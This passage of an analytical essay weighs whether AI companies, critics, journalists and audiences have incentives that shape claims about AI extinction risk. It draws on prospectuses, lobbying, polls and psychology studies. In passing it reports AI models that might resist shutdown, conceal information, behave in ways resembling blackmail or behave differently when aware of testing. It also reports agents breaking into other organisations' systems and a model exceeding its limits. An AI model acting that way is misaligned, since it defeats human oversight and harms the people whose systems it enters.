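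That result counts against the idea that Anthropic invented the danger. If the model had been ordinary, a government tester with no financial stake in the company would probably have found that. The test can't show why Anthropic announced the model as it did, and the restricted release did bring the company publicity and close dealings with large organisations. But criti-hype depends on inflated claims, and when an independent test has supported a claim, the fact that it also attracts customers is no reason to disbelieve it.

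Few of the most important claims can be tested this way. The institute could set up a network and watch what the model did to it, but nobody can run a similar trial of Amodei's view that AI might escape human control. The fact that Anthropic was right about hacking is therefore only limited evidence that it is right about extinction.

### The calls to slow down, and the share sale

The timing of the September 2026 warnings makes them the most suspicious case. In June, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a share sale. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, which asked the industry to "pace the frontier", followed in September. OpenAI's representatives told reporters that they had discussed a pause with companies including Anthropic and Google.

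Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay appeared. The contrast is awkward, but it doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere. Someone can want every company to slow down while refusing to slow down alone, just as a country can favour disarmament but keep its weapons until others agree. However, an insincere company would behave the same way, because if agreement is unlikely, it can call for a joint slowdown with little risk of having to slow down. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that some analysts thought no leading company would slow down if rivals might benefit.

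Wang and Soni reported for Reuters, which had seen Anthropic's prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to potential shareholders. In it, Anthropic said that its models might "resist shutdown", conceal information and behave in ways that resembled blackmail. It also said that models' growing awareness of being tested limited its ability to judge whether they were safe. About 80 of the 261 pages in the main body covered risks, while 48 described the business. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks.

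The length of the risk section is weaker evidence than it looks. Shareholders can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out a serious risk, so lawyers have good reason to put risks in. Risks filled 93 of the 335 pages of the prospectus Anthropic published in October. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share sales, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a great many. An executive who thought extinction was nonsense might sign the same pages on legal advice. But lawyers' caution doesn't fully explain the extinction warning, because few companies, if any, have told investors that their technology might wipe out humanity.

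Other parts of the prospectus reveal more about Anthropic's incentives. The company said that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that it had also agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over about ten years and up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX's AI business. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned slower growth could strain its finances, because much of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models while many of its costs are fixed. A real slowdown in AI development could therefore hurt Anthropic badly, unless it hurt competitors more or left customers free to keep buying existing models.

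Anthropic declined to say in the draft how much it spent on safety research. Earlier in September, it had said that this work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research in one sample week in July. Yet it told investors that it expected the market to reward reliable and trustworthy AI. The same sales document contained both fear of AI and confidence in Anthropic, much as one would expect from a company trying to profit from being more careful than its competitors.

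The shares went on sale at $83 in November, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and rose 17% on the first day. The seven founders sold more than 23 million of them for about $1.9 billion, a little over 1% of the value of their combined stakes, so most of their wealth still depended on the company's future. A founder in that position gains from a high share price for years, and stands to lose more from a harsh law than someone who has already sold their shares.

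### Does danger sell AI?

If warnings worked as advertising, we would expect companies to direct them at customers, encourage employees to join in, and avoid sacrificing much to issue them. We might also see evidence that buyers responded.

AI companies' advertisements don't rely on fear. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. He thinks these themes and the warnings are part of the same sales pitch. Perhaps they are, but advertisers would presumably mention danger if they thought it sold software. The warnings are more plausibly a sales pitch to investors, who may be buying a share in a technology that changes the world, than to an office manager choosing a program to summarise meetings.

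Companies don't seem to encourage their staff to warn about AI risk either. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, points to interviews in which most of the people discussing existential risk had already left the companies. He says that current employees are discouraged from speaking, mainly by workplace culture and sometimes by a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that a firm using fear as marketing wouldn't censor its own employees. That is a good argument against the simplest version of the claim that companies market through fear, but marketing departments like to control the message. A firm may benefit when its chief executive says that AI is dangerous and his company is responsible, but probably not when a researcher says that the firm is gambling with our lives.

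Public opinion also counts against the accusation that warnings about AI are advertising. Thezvi cites polls from the autumn of 2026 in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development and 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Warnings that made the public want less AI would be poor advertising. However, voters ranked AI only 22nd out of 39 issues in importance, and AI companies earn much of their money from businesses. People who want AI development to slow down may still use AI at work because their employer has bought it.

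Pauses and cancelled releases are better evidence of sincerity because they can cost money, and a company that considered the danger imaginary would have little reason to give up months of sales. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests. Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, even though Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

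These decisions are strong evidence that companies regard some present dangers as real, but weaker evidence of what anyone believes about human extinction. OpenAI's agents had already broken into other organisations' systems, and a company that expects lawsuits or angry customers has a good commercial reason to withdraw a model that exceeds its instructions. Zuckerberg said as much about Muse when he called the delay "the right thing for people and for us".

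The share sale gives only a hint of whether buyers responded to the warnings. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective investors valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, shortly after the warnings. They lowered that to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and lowered it again after technology shares fell in November. Anthropic's revenue had grown by 1,300% in a year, which is enough to explain investors' excitement without the warnings. Extinction talk may have inflated Anthropic's valuation, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. We can't tell whether the warnings raised the price, lowered it or made no difference, because we have no similar company that kept quiet to compare.

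### Do the companies want rules that protect them?

If the capture charge is right, companies will ask for rules that their smaller rivals can't afford, and resist rules that would mainly constrain themselves. Some evidence supports this. In May 2023 Altman proposed to the US Senate that a new agency license the most capable models, which could easily favour companies with large legal departments. In June *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act that would have placed heavier duties on its products.

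California offers better evidence because the text of its rules is public. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a state law, SB 53, that requires AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that included Anthropic but almost no start-ups. This is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, because a company trying to crush small rivals would be unlikely to support a law that exempted them from its heaviest duties. However, Anthropic may have already been doing much of what the law required, in which case complying cost it less than it would have cost a careless competitor of the same size.

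The charge of self-interest fits Anthropic's support for export controls better. By limiting the chips that Chinese companies can buy, the controls hold back some of Anthropic's competitors and do Anthropic little harm. Anthropic says it supports them for reasons of national security and safety, and those reasons may be good, but its stated principles and its commercial interests clearly coincide here.

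Political spending has gone to both sides of the debate over AI regulation, but by early 2026 most of the money had gone to groups that wanted lighter rules. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included Andreessen's venture capital firm and Brockman, who gave as an individual. He was president of OpenAI at the time, and its chief executive had asked for regulation. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards.

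The spending suggests that most of the industry regards strict rules as a cost. If such rules benefited the largest companies, more of the industry's money would probably go toward promoting them. Anthropic could still be supporting strict rules for its own advantage, because regulatory capture can benefit one firm at the expense of the others, and Anthropic has the strongest reputation for caution to protect. But Anthropic also listed changing regulation among the risks to its business, which would be unusual if it were promoting regulation for its own gain.

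Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for testing AI models, raised a different objection to the proposals of September 2026. He told the Los Angeles Times that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from the centre, but were offering to set the terms of their own audits and choose their own auditors. His own organisation does this work, so he has an interest in how it is arranged, though no obvious reason to want companies to have less control over it. If he's right, lenient rules that look strict are a bigger danger than strict rules that shut out competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

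Companies' voluntary actions are also informative. Anthropic once promised to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote that policy, and *Semafor* reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An exception for close competition removes the commitment just when keeping it would be expensive. Anthropic might reply that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a less careful company. That may be true, but any company could use this argument at almost any time, and it becomes more convenient as the business becomes more valuable.

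Anthropic's weakening of its promise hurts its reputation, but it also undercuts the charges that AI companies call their products dangerous to advertise them or to capture regulators. A firm that profited simply from looking frightened would have kept the dramatic promise. The change suggests that competition for customers and capital influenced the company more than the rewards of appearing cautious.

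### Do warnings of extinction protect companies from other complaints?

Kayser-Bril's best evidence is the timing. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on more powerful models. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about extinction. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's words and then praised voluntary American rules. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

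This sequence is consistent with distraction, but it would look much the same if the lobbying had succeeded for other reasons, such as European fears of falling behind the United States. Kayser-Bril offers no document or witness to show that anyone planned it, and he concedes that the executives probably noticed that the message worked and carried on. The Act that passed in 2024 added duties for the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, but it still regulated AI in areas such as hiring and credit, so talk of extinction did not displace other concerns.

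Events in 2026 don't fit the charge very well either. Khaleej Times reported that AI arguably contributed to large gains for Democrats sceptical of data centres in the US midterm elections, two months after the September warnings. Voters still cared about nearby data centres after weeks of headlines about extinction. In an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reading about existential risk didn't reduce people's concern about present harms.

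Shoker's version of the complaint is narrower and harder to dismiss. She said that talk of potential threats puts the companies in a more comfortable position than talk of surveillance, hacking or war. Potential threats can displace those subjects in an interview with an executive even if they don't displace them among voters. A journalist who spends an hour asking Amodei about superintelligence can't spend the same hour asking which governments use Claude. Researchers could test this by comparing which questions companies answer and avoid in interviews and hearings over several years, but nobody appears to have done it.

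Some of the people most worried about extinction suspect that AI executives agree AI is dangerous so that they can steer the alarm towards mild remedies, rather than exaggerating the danger to distract from complaints about data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and thinks AI will probably kill everyone, told the *Los Angeles Times* that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for action.

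### Alexander's reply to the cynics

In his October 2026 reply, Alexander calls all three accusations "clearly false". He argues that experts with no ties to the large companies are just as worried as those inside them, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

His point about outside experts shows that the fear isn't confined to people who profit from a company's share price, though the survey he cites also includes many people who are less worried. His point doesn't explain why a company publicises the fear at a particular moment. A company can have a selfish reason to repeat a true claim, as a cigarette company would if it discovered a real fault in a rival's filter.

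The historical evidence is stronger, and it includes more than Amodei's debates of 2013. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Alexander also shows that Amodei's proposed remedy goes back to at least 2017, when he worried on a podcast about companies racing one another and hoped that they could be made to cooperate. That year he also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of AI developers that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley remembered that Brockman responded by repeatedly asking how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei therefore didn't invent the call to pace the frontier for the share sale.

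But a belief can begin honestly and change later. In 2013 Amodei had no large financial interest in the answer, and by November 2026 he had one of the largest in the world. Thirteen years of running research teams, raising money and defending decisions would give anyone many chances to gather arguments for one side. His early statements rule out the theory that he invented the fear, but we can learn little from them about whether his present estimate of the danger is higher or lower than his evidence supports.

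We learn even less from them about the belief that has been most useful to Amodei, which is that a safety-minded company should build the dangerous technology itself. Someone who only thinks AI could kill everyone might campaign against it, as Coxon now does. To run Anthropic in good conscience, Amodei must also think the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. That belief justifies the company's existence, its releases and its founders' fortunes, so it deserves more suspicion than the fear of extinction does. Zuckerberg is a competitor, but he was right to ask why people who fear AI hurry to build it.

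People outside Anthropic who share Amodei's fear often reject this further belief. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Anthropic replies that it wants a "race to the top", in which its commercial success pushes other companies to compete on safety. The critics could be wrong, and they have their own reputations and organisations to protect. But both sides share the fear and disagree about whether Anthropic should be selling the product, which is roughly the split you would expect from motivated reasoning.

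Alexander is right that a plan to enrich the industry by making people hate it would be dumb, but his argument is less convincing against a company that benefits from its warnings without having planned to. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that American bans on Sunday alcohol sales had the support of both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who profited when the legal shops were closed. At an AI company, the same person can believe the warnings and profit from them, and he may find it hard to tell which motive is behind what he says. Even Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a hostile newsletter article that accuses Anthropic of wanting to be a gatekeeper, grants that most of the people who give these warnings believe them.

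## What do commentators, campaigners and journalists gain?

Many people who argue about AI risk in public have no AI to sell. They write columns, run charities, teach, make videos or report the news. But what they say can still benefit or hurt them. Frightening claims can attract readers and donations, and so can scornful ones. Changing their minds in public can lose them friends and damage their reputations.

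### Andrew Ng's list

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter to readers of The Batch, the computer scientist Andrew Ng listed what he thinks people gain by predicting disaster. He repeated the familiar charges that companies use fear to burden competitors with rules and to excite investors. He added that fear is an easy way to get attention, and that it lets companies and legislators present themselves as saviours by promising protection from dangers that others ignore. He also argued that someone who persuades lawmakers to impose safety rules can then sell companies help in obeying them, and he accused a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed Californian safety law, of having this conflict of interest.

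Ng also describes how people can become more alarmist without planning to. Someone makes a mild remark about the dangers of AI, gets praise or attention for it, and makes a stronger one. After a few rounds, they feel obliged to stay consistent with their earlier remarks. Ng says he has watched this happen, though he gives no names or numbers. His account is plausible, given how quickly the competition debaters came to believe the side they had to argue.

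But the same process could work on someone who dismisses the danger. A professor who calls extinction talk overblown may win the approval of colleagues who find the subject embarrassing. She may go on to call it nonsense, and become the sceptic whom producers ring. She too can see herself as a saviour, rescuing the public from hysteria. Ng himself runs an AI education business and invests in AI start-ups, which heavy regulation could hurt. He tells readers that he strongly favours the AI community and open-source software. He also concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he would rather argue about what a policy would do. His list is a guide to where distortion might arise, and he doesn't claim that it identifies whose beliefs are distorted.

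Reversing a public position doesn't always hurt the person who does it, and a famous person's reversal can attract press coverage. Geoffrey Hinton used to think that general AI was decades away, and when he revised that estimate and left Google in 2023, newspapers around the world reported it. The people who lose most by changing their minds are probably those whose income and friendships both depend on one answer, such as a campaigner who comes to think the danger is small, or a writer whose subscribers pay him to debunk it.

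### Do frightening headlines win readers?

Journalists need people to click on their stories. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) studied which words in headlines make people click, using data from Upworthy, a website famous for its clickbait. Between January 2013 and April 2015, Upworthy showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. The researchers obtained 22,743 trials and analysed the 12,448 left after filtering, which mainly removed trials with only one headline. Visitors saw the headlines in the analysed trials more than 205 million times.

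In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1%. These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one extra negative word would take it to about 1.42%, or three more clicks per 10,000 times the headline appeared. That is tiny for a single article, though it could matter to a site with millions of readers.

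Random assignment makes this good evidence about Upworthy's headlines, but it is much weaker evidence that the press exaggerates the dangers of AI. Words expressing fear slightly reduced clicks, contrary to the researchers' prediction, while sad words increased them and angry words made no clear difference. AI was not among the topics the researchers identified. The trials also compared different wordings of one story, whereas an editor can distort the picture more by choosing which stories to run. Negative headlines need not be alarming, either. Jacobin was being negative when it called the warnings about AI an aggressive sales pitch, so readers who favour negativity could reward contempt for the people who warn as well as the warnings themselves.

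People may choose differently when others can see them. Robertson and colleagues note that earlier research linked fear and anger to what people share, as opposed to what they click on in private. A separate study, *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, found what its title says. Frightening claims about AI may therefore do better on X than on a newspaper's front page.

A strong position in either direction helps sell a book. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*. A book arguing that the risk is perhaps 3% and hard to estimate would be difficult to sell. The newsletter Obsolete opened a post about Coxon's resignation with a notice for an event about its author's forthcoming book, also called *Obsolete*. That isn't improper, but widespread discussion of AI helps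 an author with a book coming out.

Campaigners have sought out people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where creators who used to make videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on warning viewers that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. Opponents of regulation may have used Acutus, a little-known news site. Tom's Hardware reported that the site appeared to conduct interviews by automated email, in one case under the name of a reporter whom the recipient couldn't trace. An investigator connected the site to Leading the Future, the political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI, but the connection is thin. X users had shared the site's articles only four times, and about half of that activity came from a publicist whose firm lists among its clients a consultancy headed by a co-founder of the committee.

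### An institute and a start-up

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity that Yudkowsky founded and Soares now runs, argues that superintelligence would very probably kill everyone. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate as much work as possible, have attacked MIRI's case as a set of untestable stories. Some readers replied that people who stand to get rich from AI would say that. Mechanize's defenders answered that MIRI depends on donors who are afraid of AI.

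If Yudkowsky and Soares announced tomorrow that the risk of extinction was very low, the institute would probably lose much of its funding. Two decades of arguing about superintelligence are also hard to use in another job, whereas Mechanize's engineers could take their skills to a company working on safety. But a charity can pay a good salary without ever making anyone a billionaire, as a successful start-up can. Soares used to be a software engineer at Google and Microsoft, so he could probably earn more by leaving his present job.

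Both arguments are sound, because one is about who could get richer and the other is about who would find it harder to change sides and keep their job. Mechanize's founders have more money at stake, but they don't strictly need to think AI is safe to earn it. Dario Amodei, for example, thinks AI could be catastrophic and has become enormously rich by building it. Believing that the danger is small mainly lets Mechanize's founders do profitable work with a clear conscience. The institute's staff have less to gain, but their jobs depend directly on their conclusion, since nobody will fund a campaign against a danger that the campaigners no longer believe in.

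Each side also says its views came before the money. One of Mechanize's founders points to hundreds of comments and posts, starting in 2023, in which he doubted the arguments for AI risk before he had any plan to start a company. Yudkowsky has been warning about AI for more than twenty years. He says he has changed the institute's mission twice, in 2001, when he told its main backer that building AI as fast as possible was unsafe, and in the early 2020s, when he decided that technical research wouldn't solve the problem in time. He also says a donor once gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind.

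This is decent evidence that neither man invented his opinion for the pay. But it is an incomplete test of what would happen if Yudkowsky became less worried, because both of his changes were towards greater alarm, and most of the institute's supporters today share that alarm. A gift of money can protect him against losing his salary, but he would still have to tell his friends, his staff and the readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he was wrong.

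The Mechanize founder thinks people generally overrate the influence of money on opinions about AI and underrate the influence of social groups. He may be right, and both he and Yudkowsky are subject to that influence. Someone who spends every day with people trying to automate the economy, or with people trying to prevent extinction, will hear few good arguments against the group's position.

### The motivation gap

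Suppose a student is alarmed by the institute's arguments and looks for the best replies. She finds long, careful essays, well-made videos and a prepared answer to every objection from the worried side, but only a handful of irritable articles from the other side, several of which insult the worried people without addressing their arguments. She might naturally conclude that the worried people are right.

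But the two sides have very different reasons to write. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has an obvious duty to spread the word, raise money and answer critics, while someone who finds the same arguments weak will usually move on to other things. This difference in effort is called a motivation gap. It also explains why atheists seldom go door to door, so a householder who has met many missionaries and no atheists has learned very little about whether God exists.

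A motivation gap can badly mislead anyone who judges by counting. Imagine that 1,000 well-informed people consider an argument for existential risk, and that 100 accept it and 900 reject it. If half of those who accept it write something, and one in a hundred of those who reject it do, the public sees 50 articles in favour and nine against. About 85% of the articles support a view that 10% of the people hold. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

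The nine critics won't be typical of the 900 either. Most people who find an argument unconvincing don't care enough to rebut it, so those who do often have another motive, such as political loyalty, dislike of the people involved or the pleasure of mocking them. Their articles tend to be hostile or lazy whether or not the risk is real. Poor criticism of a claim is therefore only weak evidence that the claim is true.

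The fact that one side is more motivated to write is not evidence that its claim is false, since the more motivated side is sometimes right. The scientists who warned that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer cared much more about the issue than the people who thought it was minor, and the scientists were right. A sceptic can easily misuse the argument about motivation by treating every bad article on his own side as a sign of how many good ones nobody bothered to write. Academics can also make their names by refuting a popular claim, so a serious flaw in the case for existential risk should attract at least a few able critics.

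Money can also close the gap. Climate change denial has had many skilled, well-funded advocates because fossil-fuel companies had billions of dollars to protect. For years AI companies had no comparable reason to pay for scepticism, because talk of extinction didn't threaten their profits. Now that such talk could lead to strict laws, Leading the Future has plenty of money to oppose them. But a lawmaker can vote against a bill without considering whether anyone could control a superintelligence, so money spent defeating bills may do little to improve the published case against existential risk.

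### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Before September 2026 Coxon had almost no public reputation to protect or exploit. He was a 27-year-old British mathematician who joined OpenAI in 2023 and later moved to Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he barely had an online footprint and wasn't known at OpenAI for speaking out about safety. He had stayed in pretraining even after a friend tried to talk him out of it because it could be dangerous for the world.

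On 8 September Coxon posted on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence, and said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he called for AI companies to coordinate and suggested that they might need to pause improving their models temporarily. He disclosed no secrets and rejects the word "whistleblower". In *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, Mills (2026) reports that Coxon hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners in future.

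So in the post he reported what his colleagues believed, which other insiders could confirm or deny. He also gave his own judgement about the danger, a subject on which three years of training models had given him useful but limited expertise.

Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep, and Coxon left after four. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks he was advertising the company. He did keep shares in OpenAI, but a pause would probably have made those less valuable. Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar risk when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative says he risked about $2 million in vested shares, or 85% of his family's wealth.

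Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, but he still gained something. He became the industry's most famous critic within a week and won the admiration of people whose opinion he presumably valued. He had little reason to expect that, though. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril, his post drew about one million views in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days and eventually passed 170 million.

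Some of that difference may reflect better evidence. Coxon posted soon after the attack on Hugging Face, and he had public support from Evan Hubinger and from Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team and called the account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg also thinks the public was readier to listen, because opposition to data centres had become a majority view earlier in the year. His less flattering explanation is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, so others hear it more often too. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so we can't conclude that Coxon's message is a hundred times as credible as Sharma's because his post got more than a hundred times as many views.

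The argument then turned to whether Coxon had professional help. He says he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who amplified what he said. On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked him whether he had worked with any third parties, and he replied, "Not at all." Later that month the website Pirate Wires reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with him. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, Pirate Wires cited two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September.

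That was the day after the post, so the email can't show that the firm helped write or launch it. According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a hostile account from a conservative site, Coxon told the *Washington Post* that he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote the announcement beforehand, but that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. RedState also repeats a claim that the firm had booked interviews for Soares in advance to coincide with Coxon's publicity, which is harder to reconcile with his denial. If this is true, the firm may have known the post was coming. Neither Coxon nor the firm responded to Pirate Wires.

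If the report is accurate, "Not at all" was at best incomplete, which is a reason to check what Coxon says about his own conduct. It matters much less to his claim that AI researchers fear extinction, because several of them said so under their own names. Hiring a publicist is also normal. AI companies have whole publicity departments, and DEY.'s clients have included both Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the movement that worries about extinction.

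### Who pays for the coverage?

Researchers at nonprofits were among the people who amplified Coxon. Hindustan Times reports that some of these nonprofits' funders have connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, largely through charitable giving. Many of its members consider AI a leading danger. Donors who fear AI naturally give to groups that fear it too, so the public hears more from those groups than it otherwise would, even if nobody changes their opinion because of the money.

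Wilcox (2026), in an opinion column for The Blaze, makes a similar accusation about the press, suggesting that donors who worry about AI are gaining influence over newsrooms by paying for journalism. Such a grant would give a reporter an incentive, but the column offers no evidence that one has changed a story. A fair test would compare how reporters with and without these grants covered the same events. Even a clear difference might only mean that the donors had chosen reporters who were already worried.

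Commercial publishers have their own dealings with AI companies. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, while News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, agreed in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI. Both newspapers routinely disclose these dealings when they report on OpenAI, and a reporter whose salary comes from a donor with views on AI could disclose that funding too.

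## Which conclusions about AI do audiences want to hear?

People who earn nothing from AI may still want to believe that its dangers are small, because that is reassuring, or that they are serious, because that might confirm a low opinion of technology companies. Researchers have studied several such motives, including the desire to feel safe, protect one's income, agree with one's own side and avoid being fooled. Any of these can make a person more or less worried about AI.

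If comfort were the strongest of these wishes, we would expect a fairly relaxed public, but Americans are not relaxed about AI.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, and only 9% were more excited than concerned (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). An earlier Pew survey, described in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), also found more pessimists than optimists, as did Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a May survey by CBS News (2026).

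| Poll | Adults | Question, slightly shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both? | Excited 9%, concerned 52%, both 37% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 | Will AI's impact on society over the next 20 years be positive or negative? | Positive 16%, negative 40%, equally both 31% |
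| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 1,397 | In your day-to-day life, will AI do more good than harm, or more harm than good? | Good 34%, harm 55% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 | Over the next 20 years, will AI lead to more jobs in the US, fewer, or not much difference? | More 5%, fewer 71%, little difference 10% |
| CBS News, May 2026 | 2,064 | Will AI increase, decrease or not affect the number of jobs available in the US? | Increase 18%, decrease 65%, no effect 17% |

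Whether Americans appear to be growing more worried about AI depends on the survey question. The share who were more concerned than excited jumped from 38% to 52% between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and has hardly moved since. That jump accounts for nearly all of the rise that *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) describes as happening over the years. But Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in the year to March 2026.

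Fear of extinction is common too. The research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September 2026, days after Coxon's warning. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These answers can't be converted into a p(doom), because a "moderate" risk might mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned later that month about a potential threat to human survival, but people can be concerned about something they think unlikely.

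The September warnings may not have changed many minds about the pace of AI. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In a later poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said it was developing too fast, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The comparison is rough because Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did.

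These polls can show that rich people are more hopeful than poor people, or that Republicans are calmer than Democrats, but they can't show why, because those groups also differ in what they read, what work they do and how often they use AI. We need experiments to find out whether motives change beliefs, and most of those experiments are about subjects other than AI.

### Comfort

*Information Avoidance* (2017), by Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein, reviews research on people who turn down information they know they could get for free. For example, people who have a parent with Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder with no cure, have a 50% chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show whether they did, years before any symptoms, but most don't take it. In a milder case, one study found that investors logged in to their accounts 9.5% less often after the market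 fell.

People can also avoid information they have already received, by ignoring it, explaining it away or forgetting it. Most people can do little about existential risk from AI, so someone who skips an article about it feels calmer and loses almost nothing.

A reader's beliefs about AI become distorted if she skips the frightening articles, reads the soothing ones and then treats what she has read as a fair sample. In the same way, an investor who checks his account only on good days will come to think he is richer than he is, unless he remembers which days he left out. Skipping an article doesn't by itself distort her beliefs, because a person who reads nothing about AI keeps the beliefs she had.

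The wish for comfort can also make people favour alarming conclusions. Someone who gave up a career he loved because he expected AI to end the world by 2035 has a reason to avoid evidence that the world will be fine, since it would mean he gave up the career for nothing. Uncertainty can also be harder to bear than bad news. In a 2016 experiment by Archy de Berker and colleagues, volunteers guessed whether a snake was hiding under a rock on a screen, and got a painful electric shock whenever there was. They were most stressed when the chance of a shock was 50%, and less stressed when it was certain. Deciding that we are all doomed might therefore bring some relief, though nobody seems to have tested this with AI.

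Even the evidence about investors is mixed. A study of British investors found that they checked their portfolios more often after both good and bad days. Some people respond to a threat by watching it closely, and they may read every alarming article about AI out of the same worry that leads others to avoid such articles.

### Livelihood

The best evidence that owning shares can change political opinions comes from Israel. Before the 2015 election, the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), they report that these voters became more likely to support parties that favoured the peace process. The voters also became more aware of the economic risks of conflict, so the assets may have changed their votes partly by giving them a reason to learn about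 the economy. Someone who buys AI shares may likewise start reading about AI, and could become more worried as a result.

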